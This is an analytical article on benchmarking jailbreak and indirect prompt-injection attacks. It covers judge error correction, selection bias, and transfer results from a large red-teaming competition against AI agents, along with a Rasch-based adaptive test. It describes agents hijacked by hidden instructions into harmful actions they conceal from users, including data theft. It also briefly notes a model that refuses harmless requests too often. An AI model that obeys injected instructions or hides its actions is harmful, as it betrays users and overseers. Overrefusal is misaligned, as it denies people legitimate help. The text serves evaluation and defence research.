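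The number of tries can change which of two attack methods looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. In the original set-up, the first method got one response per request and succeeded 32% of the time, while the second got up to 25 and succeeded 64% of the time. When both got at most five, the first succeeded 66% of the time and the second 16%. The change also cut the second method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

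### Judging

An automated judge can miss harmful responses and can flag harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues use the standard formula for the effect of both errors:

observed rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, the share of responses that are harmful by the criterion testers care about. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge marks as harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmful.

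In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The observed rates are nevertheless 46% for model A and 60% for model B. The error rates behind those figures follow from the formula. On A, the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, and on B it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%:

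A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

B looks 0.57 logits less resistant than A, although the two are equally resistant. The judge is equally accurate on both, so checking its overall accuracy on each model would not reveal the problem.

Changing the judge can reverse the order of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which one attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With a judge built on ChatGPT, the figures were 64% and 36%. The study also reported that both kinds of judge often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

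Errors that affect a model's whole column mostly bias its estimated resistance, as they would in the four-model matrix. False positives also compress the scale, because they keep observed rates from falling near zero. With the error rates above, two sources whose attacks truly succeed 5% and 50% of the time should be 2.9 logits apart, but they appear only 1.3 apart on A and 1.1 on B.

Errors that depend on both the attack and the model are harder to spot. Suppose the judge makes its extra errors on B only when B is responding to attacks from one source. That cell is then 0.57 logits too high, and all the others are right. In a full ten-by-ten matrix, the fit would assign a little of the excess to the source's strength and to B's resistance. The other 81%, or 0.46 logits, would stay in the cell as a residual, as if that source's attacks worked unusually well on B. Repeating the test with the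 same judge would reproduce the residual, so it could easily be mistaken for a real effect.

There is evidence that judges err in this way. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 responses from four open-weight models to plain requests and four attack methods. They compared four automated judges with the human labels, using a balanced sample on which guessing would be right half the time. On plain requests, one judge was right about 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Which attacks were hardest to judge depended on the responding model, and averaging the judges' scores did not fix the problem.

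Those accuracy figures exaggerate how bad judges are in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. The labels also provide little evidence of how often judges miss harmful responses. But most attack tests count flagged responses as successes, and many of the flagged responses here were false alarms. In one comparison, the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms.

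Nguyen and colleagues also show how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attack methods against three open-weight models on 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. A keyword check counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each response a risk score. The third judge, a Qwen3 model, used a written rubric to assess whether the response was a refusal, how specific it was and how convincing it was.

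One family of translation-based attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the keyword check, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the rubric judge. It ranked first of the eight on the first two measures and last on the third. Much of the disagreement came from responses that merely translated the request back into English. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 did this. But the rubric judge wasn't always the strictest. For another method, it counted 56 successes in 150 cases, while the classifier counted none.

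The models' order held up much better. Averaging Nguyen and colleagues' results over the eight methods gives the following success rates.

| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Rubric judge | 10% | 23% | 47% |

All three judges ranked Llama 2 as the most resistant model and Vicuna as the least. For a transfer matrix, this suggests that estimates of attack strength may depend more on the judge than estimates of resistance do. The study is small, though, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the complete experiment or check the rubric judge against independent human labels. The same Qwen3 model also helped to produce some of the attacks. The three judges also define success differently, so not all of their disagreements are errors.

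Retries make judging errors worse, because each extra response is another chance for a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would count 39.5% of goals as successes after 50 tries, even if no response were harmful. They also sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain requests 100 times. The keyword check found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% and the rubric judge for 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%.

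If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Since 1978, epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI judges, using a sample of human labels to estimate the error rates. In the example, it gives the correct rate for both models, (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for B.

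But the correction can make the comparison worse if testers use one pair of error rates for every model, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. Averaged over A and B, the judge's TPR is 83% and its FPR is 23%. With those figures, the corrected rates are 38% for A and 62% for B, so the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. The closer the TPR is to the FPR, the more the correction magnifies such mistakes.

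A full ten-by-ten matrix has a hundred cells, and labelling enough responses to estimate error rates for each one would be expensive. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and each attack method. For a transfer matrix, it would also make sense to label extra responses from the cells with the largest residuals, because readers will take those as evidence of pair-specific transfer.

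### A model's own attacks

Testers usually keep an attack because it worked on the source model. If they then report how often the kept attacks worked during the search, the rate is 100% for every model. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) makes this point about language tests that consist only of questions a particular model got wrong. That model must score zero, and very similar models will also do badly, regardless of their ability.

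Part of the high success rate is luck. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate attacks, of which 100 work 80% of the time and 900 work 10% of the time. It tries each one once and keeps those that succeed, on average 80 of the good attacks and 90 of the poor ones. When testers rerun these 170 attacks, about 43% will work, even though neither the model nor the attacks have changed. If the search had required two successes in a row, it would have kept 73 attacks, and about 71% of them would have worked on the next run. Monteuuis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real searches, where requiring ten successes in a row before keeping an attack raised its later success rate by 12 to 30 points.

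Rerunning the attacks removes this bias, as long as testers count every attack they kept and don't select again after the rerun. The large public prompt injection competition reran attacks on the models they came from. But if the same judge scores both the search and the rerun, some attacks may be counted as successes both times because they reliably fool the judge.

Rerunning an attack does not remove the advantage it gains when the search tailors it to one model's peculiarities. This advantage is real and matters to anyone who wants to know how the model would fare against an attacker with access to it, but it is specific to that pairing of attack and model. If an analyst treats an own-model cell like any other, the analysis will count part of this advantage as low resistance in the model or high strength in its attacks.

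*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect in language tests before chatbots became common. The researchers started with four standard test sets. Two required models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and two contained multiple-choice questions that needed common sense. The researchers used each of 18 language models in turn as an "adversary" to filter out easy questions. They trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the questions, dropped every question that at least 75% of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process on what remained. They then gave the surviving questions to all 18 models, which in effect produced a transfer matrix with adversaries as rows and tested models as columns.

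Filtering with a stronger adversary left questions that were harder for almost every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45% (guessing would get about 33%). Models were also hurt more by their own filter than by other models' filters. No model rose in the ranking when it served as the adversary, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places.

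Luck is unlikely to explain these drops. The tested models came from separate training runs and shared only their original pretraining with the versions used to filter the questions, so the filtered questions must have exploited something that persists across runs. Leaving out the diagonal of an attack matrix may therefore not remove all of the own-model effect, because some of it could appear in the cells between two models built on the same pretrained base.

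The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next, even apart from the own-model effect. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering may favour some models over others, or may leave so many hard questions that the scores bunch together and the order depends on chance. On the two sentence tests, scores were between roughly 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

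Filtering also selected questions that people disagreed about. On MNLI, average agreement among human annotators was 88.5% for the full set and 73.2% for the questions that survived the strongest adversary. These questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. An attack search that relies on a judge can go wrong in a similar way, by collecting borderline responses that the judge happens to label harmful.

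Phang and colleagues also looked at questions that people had written to fool a particular model. For one test set, ANLI, people wrote questions in three rounds, the first against BERT-Large and the other two against RoBERTa-Large. Most models did no better than guessing on the last two rounds, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than guessing. If the questions were merely hard for it, it would have scored about as well as a guesser, so its lower score is a clear sign that the questions were selected because it got them wrong. For a second set, AdversarialQA, people wrote questions against three different models, and again stronger adversary models led to harder questions for all models.

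The evidence from human-written questions is thin because Phang and colleagues tested only two of the adversaries, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. They say they can't draw strong conclusions from it, and that none of their results rule out adversarial tests. Most of their models were also of one type, built to process text rather than generate it, and were much smaller than today's. Their advice to test on a wide range of models, and not to use the adversary's own score to measure how hard a test is, still applies to attacks.

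An analyst can follow that advice by fitting the scale without the own-model cells. *Dynamic Boundary Evaluation*, a method for adding new test items to an existing scale, does this in one of its checks. The analyst can instead keep those cells and add an own-model bonus to the statistical model, so that the predicted logit on the diagonal is strength minus resistance plus the bonus. A single bonus shared by all AI models adds one parameter and estimates how much attackers gain by adapting to their target, assuming that the gain is the same for every model.

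### What to keep the same in every cell

Every row should cover the same goals. If a search fails on the hardest goals for a resistant model, it will find attacks only for easier goals, and the row will look stronger than it should. Testers can avoid this by comparing rows only on goals that every row covers. The goals also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that an earlier study had listed as forbidden political activities. They found that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

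Each attack should get the same number of tries on every target, and each cell of the matrix should show the average success rate per try. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every response in order, along with failed calls and retries. Readers can use those records to calculate a best-of-ten rate, whereas they can't work out the average from a best-of-ten rate alone.

The sampling settings include the temperature, the limit on response length and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that a developer gives a model. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, replayed fixed attacks on seven open-weight models and changed only the system prompt. The new prompts described personality traits and had nothing to do with safety, but one method's success rate rose from 2% to 58% on Llama 2 7B, and another's fell from 54%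 to 2% on Llama 3.1 8B. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make every model's responses repeatable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting, and the responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

Testers should score every cell with the same version of the judge, using the same instructions, threshold and temperature, and preferably not with the judge that guided the search. They should publish the judge's error rates by target model and attack method, and save the responses so others can rescore them. For each diagonal cell, they should state whether the figure comes from the original search or a rerun, how many successes an attack needed before they kept it, and whether they included the cell in the fit.

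## A public prompt injection competition: attacks found on thirteen models, replayed on fifteen

The four-model matrix was too small to show whether attacks found on a more resistant model are stronger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition in indirect prompt injection that produced a much larger matrix, with thirteen source models, fifteen targets and 2,679 attacks. Its rows differ too much for sampling error to explain the overall pattern. The pattern has several other possible explanations, but some of them would reveal little about how the models work.

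An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. An indirect prompt injection uses instructions hidden in what the agent reads to make it do something harmful that the user never asked for. The victim is the user, who in a typical jailbreak would be the attacker. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also calls this "agent hijacking" and gives the theft of a user's private data as an example.

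### How the competition worked

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the three-week competition with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people attacked thirteen models in 41 scenarios. Of these scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools such as shopping or home-automation services, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

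Each scenario fixed the user's task, the place where the attacker could insert text, and the harmful action the attacker had to trigger. An attack normally succeeded only if the agent carried out the action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. A program checked the action and a language model scored the reply, but nine scenarios used only one of these checks. Attackers saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they needed, which real attackers rarely do. Gray Swan therefore treats the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

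Participants made about 272,000 attempts and submitted about 68,000 of them for judging. Of those submitted, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of all attempts. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model faced different attempts, so differences between these rates may partly reflect differences in the attacks, as with any scores from regenerated attacks.

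### The replay

Replaying every attempt was impractical, so Gray Swan sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. The resulting 2,679 attacks included 344 found on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 found on Opus 4.5, where successes were rare. Gray Swan then ran each attack once on all thirteen models, including the one it was found on, and on two models that had not been in the competition. It did not run the 230 attacks from computer-use scenarios on the four targets that can't process images.

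| Source model | Attacks replayed | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 44 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 (OpenAI), Grok 4 (xAI) | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, more than 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (Alibaba) | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat the most robust model worked on many others, while attacks that beat Qwen3 VL almost never worked on the best Claude models. The highest and lowest rates are imprecise. The 0% figure is rounded, so it could include one success in 276 attacks, and the true rate could be about 1%. No whole number of successes out of 44 rounds to 44% or 81%, so both ends of the Opus range probably come from the targets without image support, which were tested on only some of those 44 attacks.

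Attacks did not always work again on the model they were found on. At least half did on the Claude and GPT models, about the same share as on the much less robust Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. If every attempt on Opus had had the same 0.5% chance of success, only about one successful attack in 200 would have worked again. The attempts must therefore have differed enormously in strength, at least against Opus.

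These reruns also count towards each model's overall replay rate, which matters most for Opus. Its rate was 2.5%, or about 67 successful attacks. At least 22 of those were found on Opus itself, and at least 15 more were found on Sonnet 4.5, the only other model whose attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time on Opus. Together, the attacks found on these two models made up 7% of all attacks but more than half of the successes against Opus. Without the attacks found on Opus, its rate would be at most about 1.7%.

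The replay also changed the ranking among the most vulnerable models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the worst record in the competition, but in the replay 45% of attacks worked on it, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Nova 1 Premier. The replay is the fairer comparison because all three models faced the same attacks. More of those attacks had been found on Gemini than on any other model, which would tend to raise its rate, so they don't explain its better position.

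The mix of scenarios may be part of the explanation. In the competition, attackers succeeded on 16.2% of attempts against Gemini in computer-use scenarios and 8.9% in tool-use scenarios. Computer-use attacks made up only 9% of the replay. But Gemini would have ranked last in the competition even without the computer-use scenarios, although by a smaller margin, so something else must have contributed.

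Participants may also have found an effective attack and used it repeatedly. Successes against Gemini came faster for a while between roughly 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Gray Swan suggests this kind of reuse may be why. Reuse raises the competition rate, but the limit of nine attacks per scenario keeps it from dominating the replay. Qwen3 VL had a similar burst, however, so reuse can't be the whole explanation either.

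### Deeper flaws or stronger attacks?

Gray Swan and its co-authors take the asymmetry as a sign that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental flaws in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler tricks that better-trained models resist. In Gray Swan's own summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) goes further and says that attackers who crack the most robust model "likely crack everything". CAISI reports only that attacks from more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around.

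The same pattern would appear without any special flaw, because a resistant model filters out most of the weak attacks. Suppose attackers try the same 1,000 attacks on a weak model with resistance 0 and a resistant model with resistance 4. Of the attacks, 900 have strength 0 and 100 have strength 4. Under the Rasch model, an attack works 50% of the time when its strength equals the model's resistance, 98.2% when its strength is 4 logits higher, and 1.8% when it is 4 logits lower. The expected numbers of successes are as follows.

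| | Attacks of strength 0 | Attacks of strength 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Succeed on the weak model | 450 | 98 | 548 |
| Succeed on the resistant model | 16 | 50 | 66 |

Strong attacks are a tenth of the attempts but three-quarters of the successes on the resistant model. When those 66 successful attacks are replayed on the weak model, 98.2% of the 50 strong ones work, or 49, and half of the 16 weak ones work, or 8. The total is 57 out of 66, or 86%.

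In the other direction, testers replay the 548 successes from the weak model on the resistant one. Half of the 98 strong attacks work (49), as do 1.8% of the 450 weak ones (8). The total is again 57, but out of 548 attacks, or 10%.

The number is the same because an attack has to beat both models in either case. Only the total it is divided by changes, so the ratio between the two transfer rates is the ratio between the original success rates:

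(resistant to weak) / (weak to resistant) = (success rate on weak) / (success rate on resistant) = 54.8% / 6.6% ≈ 8.3

Some of this asymmetry comes from the targets, since almost any attack succeeds more often on the weak model. To compare the attacks alone, we can try both sets on a third model with resistance 2. The original 1,000 attacks would succeed 20% of the time on it. The ones that beat the weak model would succeed 26%, and the ones that beat the resistant model 69%. Selection alone therefore makes attacks from resistant models transfer better to the same target.

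*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 630 prompt injections on six models, without searching for attacks on any particular model, and calculated how often an injection that beat one model also beat another. 72 injections beat both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is 90.0% of the 80 that beat GPT-5 and 56.2% of the 128 that beat Sonnet. 71 beat both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which is 88.8% of the 80 that beat GPT-5 but only 26.0% of the 273 that beat DeepSeek-R1.

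Korgul and colleagues also conclude that attacks transfer better from more robust agents, and they warn that attackers could develop injections on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. That prediction is sound, but their results suggest that the robustness need not come from safety training. Only 17% of the injections worked on Llama 4 Maverick, but it also completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks when not under attack. It probably avoided many injections because it was a poor agent. A similar share of the injections, 20%, worked on Sonnet 3.7, which completed 83% of its ordinary tasks.

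On the four other models, the injections that beat Llama worked 68.5% of the time on average, nearly as often as those that beat Sonnet (70.3%). Llama's should have done worse if strong safety training were what made a source's attacks transfer. A low attack success rate on the source model was enough to select injections that transfer well, whatever made the rate low.

The competition's results roughly fit the same arithmetic. Attackers succeeded 17 times as often on Gemini 2.5 Pro as on Opus 4.5. If both models had faced the same attempts, attacks found on Gemini should work on Opus about a seventeenth as often as attacks found on Opus work on Gemini, or 3–5% of the time. The actual rate is at most 10%. The fit is worse for Sonnet 4.5, on which attackers succeeded twice as often as on Opus. Attacks found on Sonnet should work on Opus 22–40% of the time, but the lowest rate in Sonnet's row,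 presumably the one for Opus, is 12%.

In the two-model example, 59% of successful attacks would work again on the weak model but only 38% on the resistant one, whereas the robust models in the competition did not have lower rerun rates. The competition's result could come from a wider spread of attack strengths, or from attacks being tailored to their source model, which selection on general strength does not account for.

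### How to tell the two explanations apart

The explanations are compatible. Selection explains why strong attacks collect in the rows of resistant models, and deeper flaws may make some attacks strong. But selection is enough to produce the asymmetry, so the asymmetry by itself isn't evidence of deeper flaws. Such evidence would have to show that an attack's source predicts its success even after accounting for its strength.

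Testers could check this by running each attack many times on a reference panel to measure its strength. They would then pair attacks found on Opus with equally strong attacks found on Qwen3 VL and try both on models outside the panel. If only strength matters, the two sets should do equally well. If the Opus attacks exploit something more general, they should do better, particularly on models unlike those in the panel. One run per attack, as in the replay, would be too few, because a single success can't distinguish a strong attack from a weak one that worked by chance.

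It would also help to replay a random sample of all the attempts, including failures, on every model. Testers could then estimate how strengths were distributed before selection and calculate how large an asymmetry to expect from selection alone. A larger asymmetry would need some other explanation.

Training could also test the idea of deeper flaws. Developers could train one copy of a model to resist attacks found on Opus and another to resist equally strong attacks found on other models. If the Opus attacks exploit a more fundamental flaw, the first copy should become more resistant than the second to attacks that neither saw in training.

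### Easier scenarios, borrowed attacks and uneven effort

The attacks found on Opus may also have come from easier scenarios. Attackers beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition, but they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Suppose that, on a third model, attacks work 75% of the time in the 13 scenarios where Opus failed and 30% of the time in the other 24. Attacks from only those 13 scenarios would transfer at 75%, while attacks spread evenly over all 37 would transfer at 46%, even if both sets were equally effective within each scenario.

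The sampling rule probably widens this gap. Participants had only about 60 successful attacks against Opus, so the sample of 44 includes most of them, whatever the scenario. They had nearly 1,700 against Gemini. The limit of nine per scenario excludes most successes from scenarios where Gemini failed often, but few from those where it rarely failed. Attacks from hard scenarios therefore make up a larger share of the sample in Gemini's row than of all successful attacks against Gemini.

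Most models were most vulnerable in tool-use scenarios, but Opus was more vulnerable in computer-use scenarios, where 1.1% of attempts succeeded, than in tool-use scenarios, where 0.6% did. Opus's row may therefore contain an unusual mix of scenarios.

A similar shift appears in the fixed set of 630 injections. Korgul and colleagues placed each injection in one of two kinds of page element, depending on the task. The more effective kind accounted for 77 of the 80 successes (96%) against GPT-5, but only 70% of those against DeepSeek-R1. In both cases, an analyst could compare rows using only the scenarios they share, or add a term for each scenario's difficulty to the logit model.

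Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, and Gray Swan acknowledges that this may inflate transfer. For example, someone might develop an attack on Qwen3 VL, find that it also works on Opus, and submit both successes. The Opus row would then include an attack already known to work on Qwen3 VL. Gray Swan removed exact duplicates only within the same model and scenario, so the same text can appear in several rows. If many of the 44 Opus attacks began on weaker models, their measured transfer to those models partly repeats earlier successes.

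The effort behind each row also varied. Opus received about 12,000 attempts and Gemini about 19,600, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Gray Swan tried to reduce bias by hiding the models' names behind aliases that differed for each participant. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Gray Swan found no clear relationship between the number of attackers and how often attacks on a model succeeded.

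This is reassuring about the number of attackers but not about their skill. If beginners gave up on Opus while experts persisted, experts wrote a disproportionate share of the attacks that beat it, and those attacks could be stronger than selection by Opus alone would make them. With a record of who wrote each attack, an analyst could compare the same person's attacks on different models.

### Attack templates that worked on up to nine models

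Gray Swan also searched for near-identical attacks that had succeeded in different scenarios and on different models. It used a language model to turn the text of each successful attack into a list of numbers, linked attacks whose numbers were very similar, and kept the linked groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest of the five remaining groups contains 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The other four groups have 6 to 19 attacks each and cover three to eight scenarios and five to nine models.

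Gray Swan takes the largest group as a sign that the major models share weaknesses, perhaps because developers train them to follow instructions in similar ways. CAISI says more cautiously that such attacks potentially exploit shared weaknesses. The results show that some attacks need little adaptation to work on models from several developers. A defence that blocked only one exact wording in one scenario would probably miss the rest of the group.

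But the groups contain only successful attacks, so a count of nine models is not a success rate. A group counts as working on nine models if, for each of the nine, at least one attack in the group succeeded, even if participants tried similar attacks on the same models hundreds of times and failed. Some attacks in the group may also not have been tried on every model.

A strong attack would also beat many models if they differed only in overall resistance. A template would be evidence of a particular shared weakness only if it worked much better on some models than on others of equal resistance. A single person wrote all the attacks in each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios, and nine people contributed to the fifth. Gray Swan notes that participants may also have written similar attacks because they already knew the same techniques, so several people using a template doesn't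 mean they discovered it independently.

Success rates varied less across attack strategies than across models. Gray Swan sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, whose success rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3%, compared with 0.5% to 8.5% across models. An attempt could use several strategies at once, and skilled participants may have preferred some of them, so the rates don't isolate each strategy's effect. Still, the high rerun rates imply that individual attacks differ greatly in strength, and most of that variation must be between attacks that use the same strategy.

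### Adding new models to the matrix

Once testers have a set of attacks, they can add a new target without running another competition. Gray Swan did this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, where 16% of the attacks worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also added a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before answering. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time on that version, compared with 30% on the reasoning version from the competition. The attacks act as anchors because their results on the earlier models show how strong they are.

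New targets have an advantage over the original ones because no attack was chosen for having worked on a new target. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate includes 344 attacks found on it, while Gemini 3 Pro's includes none found on it. This can't explain much of the 29-point gap between them. Even if all 344 had worked again, removing them would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate only to about 37%. For Kimi K2, the bias makes the reported difference smaller, since the reasoning version had the lower rate even though its rate includes attacks found on it.

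Replaying attacks on a new model adds a column to the transfer matrix but no row. The replay shows how well Gemini 3 Pro resists attacks that people found on other models, but not what they would find if they searched on Gemini 3 Pro itself.

Anthropic used a later set of 1,130 attacks in its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. The attacks come from a follow-up competition with 28 new scenarios and were chosen because they transferred well. Anthropic reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding within fifteen attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested the Claude models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some, so safeguards don't explain Claude's lead.

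Choosing attacks that transfer well makes the set more useful for testing new models, but it also removes attacks that exploit one model's peculiarities. A model with an unusual weakness could do well despite it. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others, because that model was in the competition that supplied the attacks.

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same chance, at least one of fifteen would succeed 38% of the time. The reported rate was 20.0%, so the chances of success varied widely here too.

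Like any anchors, replayed attacks become less reliable if developers train on them. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models to help them improve their defences, but withheld the rest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, lists prompt injection tasks from Gray Swan among the model's safety training data. The report doesn't specify whether these include competition attacks. If they do, a replay would overstate Beam's resistance.

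## Dynamic Boundary Evaluation: placing newly generated test items on an existing scale

Attacks replayed from the competition show how a new model handles what people found on other models. If testers also search for attacks on the new model itself, they need to know how strong those attacks are, which they can't determine from that model's own results. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) measures attack strength on a fixed panel of nine other models. Its method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, places a new model on a scale fitted in advance and generates new test items only if the model lies outside the range the panel covers.

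The search looks for items that the new model fails about half the time, so models can be compared only by the strength of those items. A model that fails half of a set of strong attacks is more resistant than one that fails half of a set of weak ones.

Wang and colleagues built separate scales for four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look suspicious, following detailed instructions, and sticking to a correct answer under pressure. In the refusal category, each item is a harmful request, either plain or with up to three alterations that make refusal less likely. A model passes if an AI judge rates its response as safe. The scale is a Rasch model in which "ability" means an AI model's resistance to attack and "difficulty" means the attack's strength.

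The judge counts empty and off-topic answers as safe, so a pass doesn't always mean the model refused. A model can also become more resistant by refusing too much. Qwen3-30B-A3B ranked first in the panel for refusing harmful requests but last for answering harmless ones.

### Nine models, 40 trials and 293 anchors

The panel consists of three Qwen models, three Gemma, two Mistral and one DeepSeek, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Limiting each family to three models keeps any one family's quirks from dominating the scale. Wang and colleagues generated 500 refusal items at random and gave each one to every panel model up to 40 times, for a maximum of 9 × 500 × 40 = 180,000 responses. A cell in this table is one model's result on one item, whereas a cell in a transfer matrix averages over all the attacks from one source.

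Repeated trials help distinguish chance from a failure of the Rasch model. Suppose the scale predicts that a model will resist an item 50% of the time, but the true rate is 80%. We could learn almost nothing about this error from a single response. With 40 responses, the standard error of the observed rate is about 8 percentage points, so a 30-point error is obvious.

Many random items are uninformative because every panel model resists them or none does. Wang and colleagues kept an item as an anchor only if at least one panel model resisted it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 293 of the 500. They also tried filtering by the average resistance rate across the panel, but this can keep items that every model either always or never resists. If eight models always resist an item and the ninth never does, the average is a usable-looking 89%, but the responses show only which models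 the item separates, not how strong it is. One filter based on the average kept an item whose strength had a calculated standard error of about a million logits, while the largest standard error under the rule they chose was 0.40.

The rule also lets testers collect fewer responses. They can give each panel model 14 trials on an item and drop the item if every model has either passed all 14 or failed all 14. Only the remaining items get the other 26 trials, which saves about 12% of the responses in the refusal category. A model with a true pass rate of 20% would fail all 14 trials only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴), so this drops few good items.

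The Rasch fit then finds the resistances and strengths that make the observed counts most likely, with the average resistance set to zero. The table shows the resistances Wang and colleagues estimated for the panel models by fitting all 500 items. The last column comes from a later test in which they searched for new items on each panel model.

| Panel model | Resistance | Predicted pass rate on items generated for it |
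|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +1.41 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.26 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.15 | 55% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | −0.09 | 54% |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.12 | 52% |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.16 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.31 | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.38 | 47% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −0.77 | 71% |

On the 293 anchors alone, the panel runs from −0.76 to +1.05. The choice of items therefore moved the top model by 0.36 logits.

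### How a new model and its items join the scale

A new model first takes a short adaptive test. Testers give it five anchors spread across the range of strengths, 40 times each, and estimate its resistance. They then repeatedly choose the anchor with an expected pass rate closest to 50%, because its result is the hardest to predict and so the most informative. The test stops once the estimate has moved by less than 0.02 logits three times in a row, or after about 50 anchors.

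Other researchers had developed this approach for ordinary benchmarks. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) also fits a Rasch scale and then tailors the questions to each model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) separated the benefits of the two steps and found that the statistical scale made scores more valid and adaptive question selection made them less variable.

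If the new model's estimated resistance stays more than half a logit outside the panel's range for two rounds, the program starts searching for new items. In each round it picks a request and a set of alterations, tries the resulting item on the new model, and assigns a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the pass rate. The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and falls to 0 if the model always or never passes. If the model passes an item too often, the program shifts towards more alterations, and if it passes too rarely, towards fewer. The program keeps refusal items with a pass rate between 40% and 60%, and stops when it has 50 of them or the search stalls.

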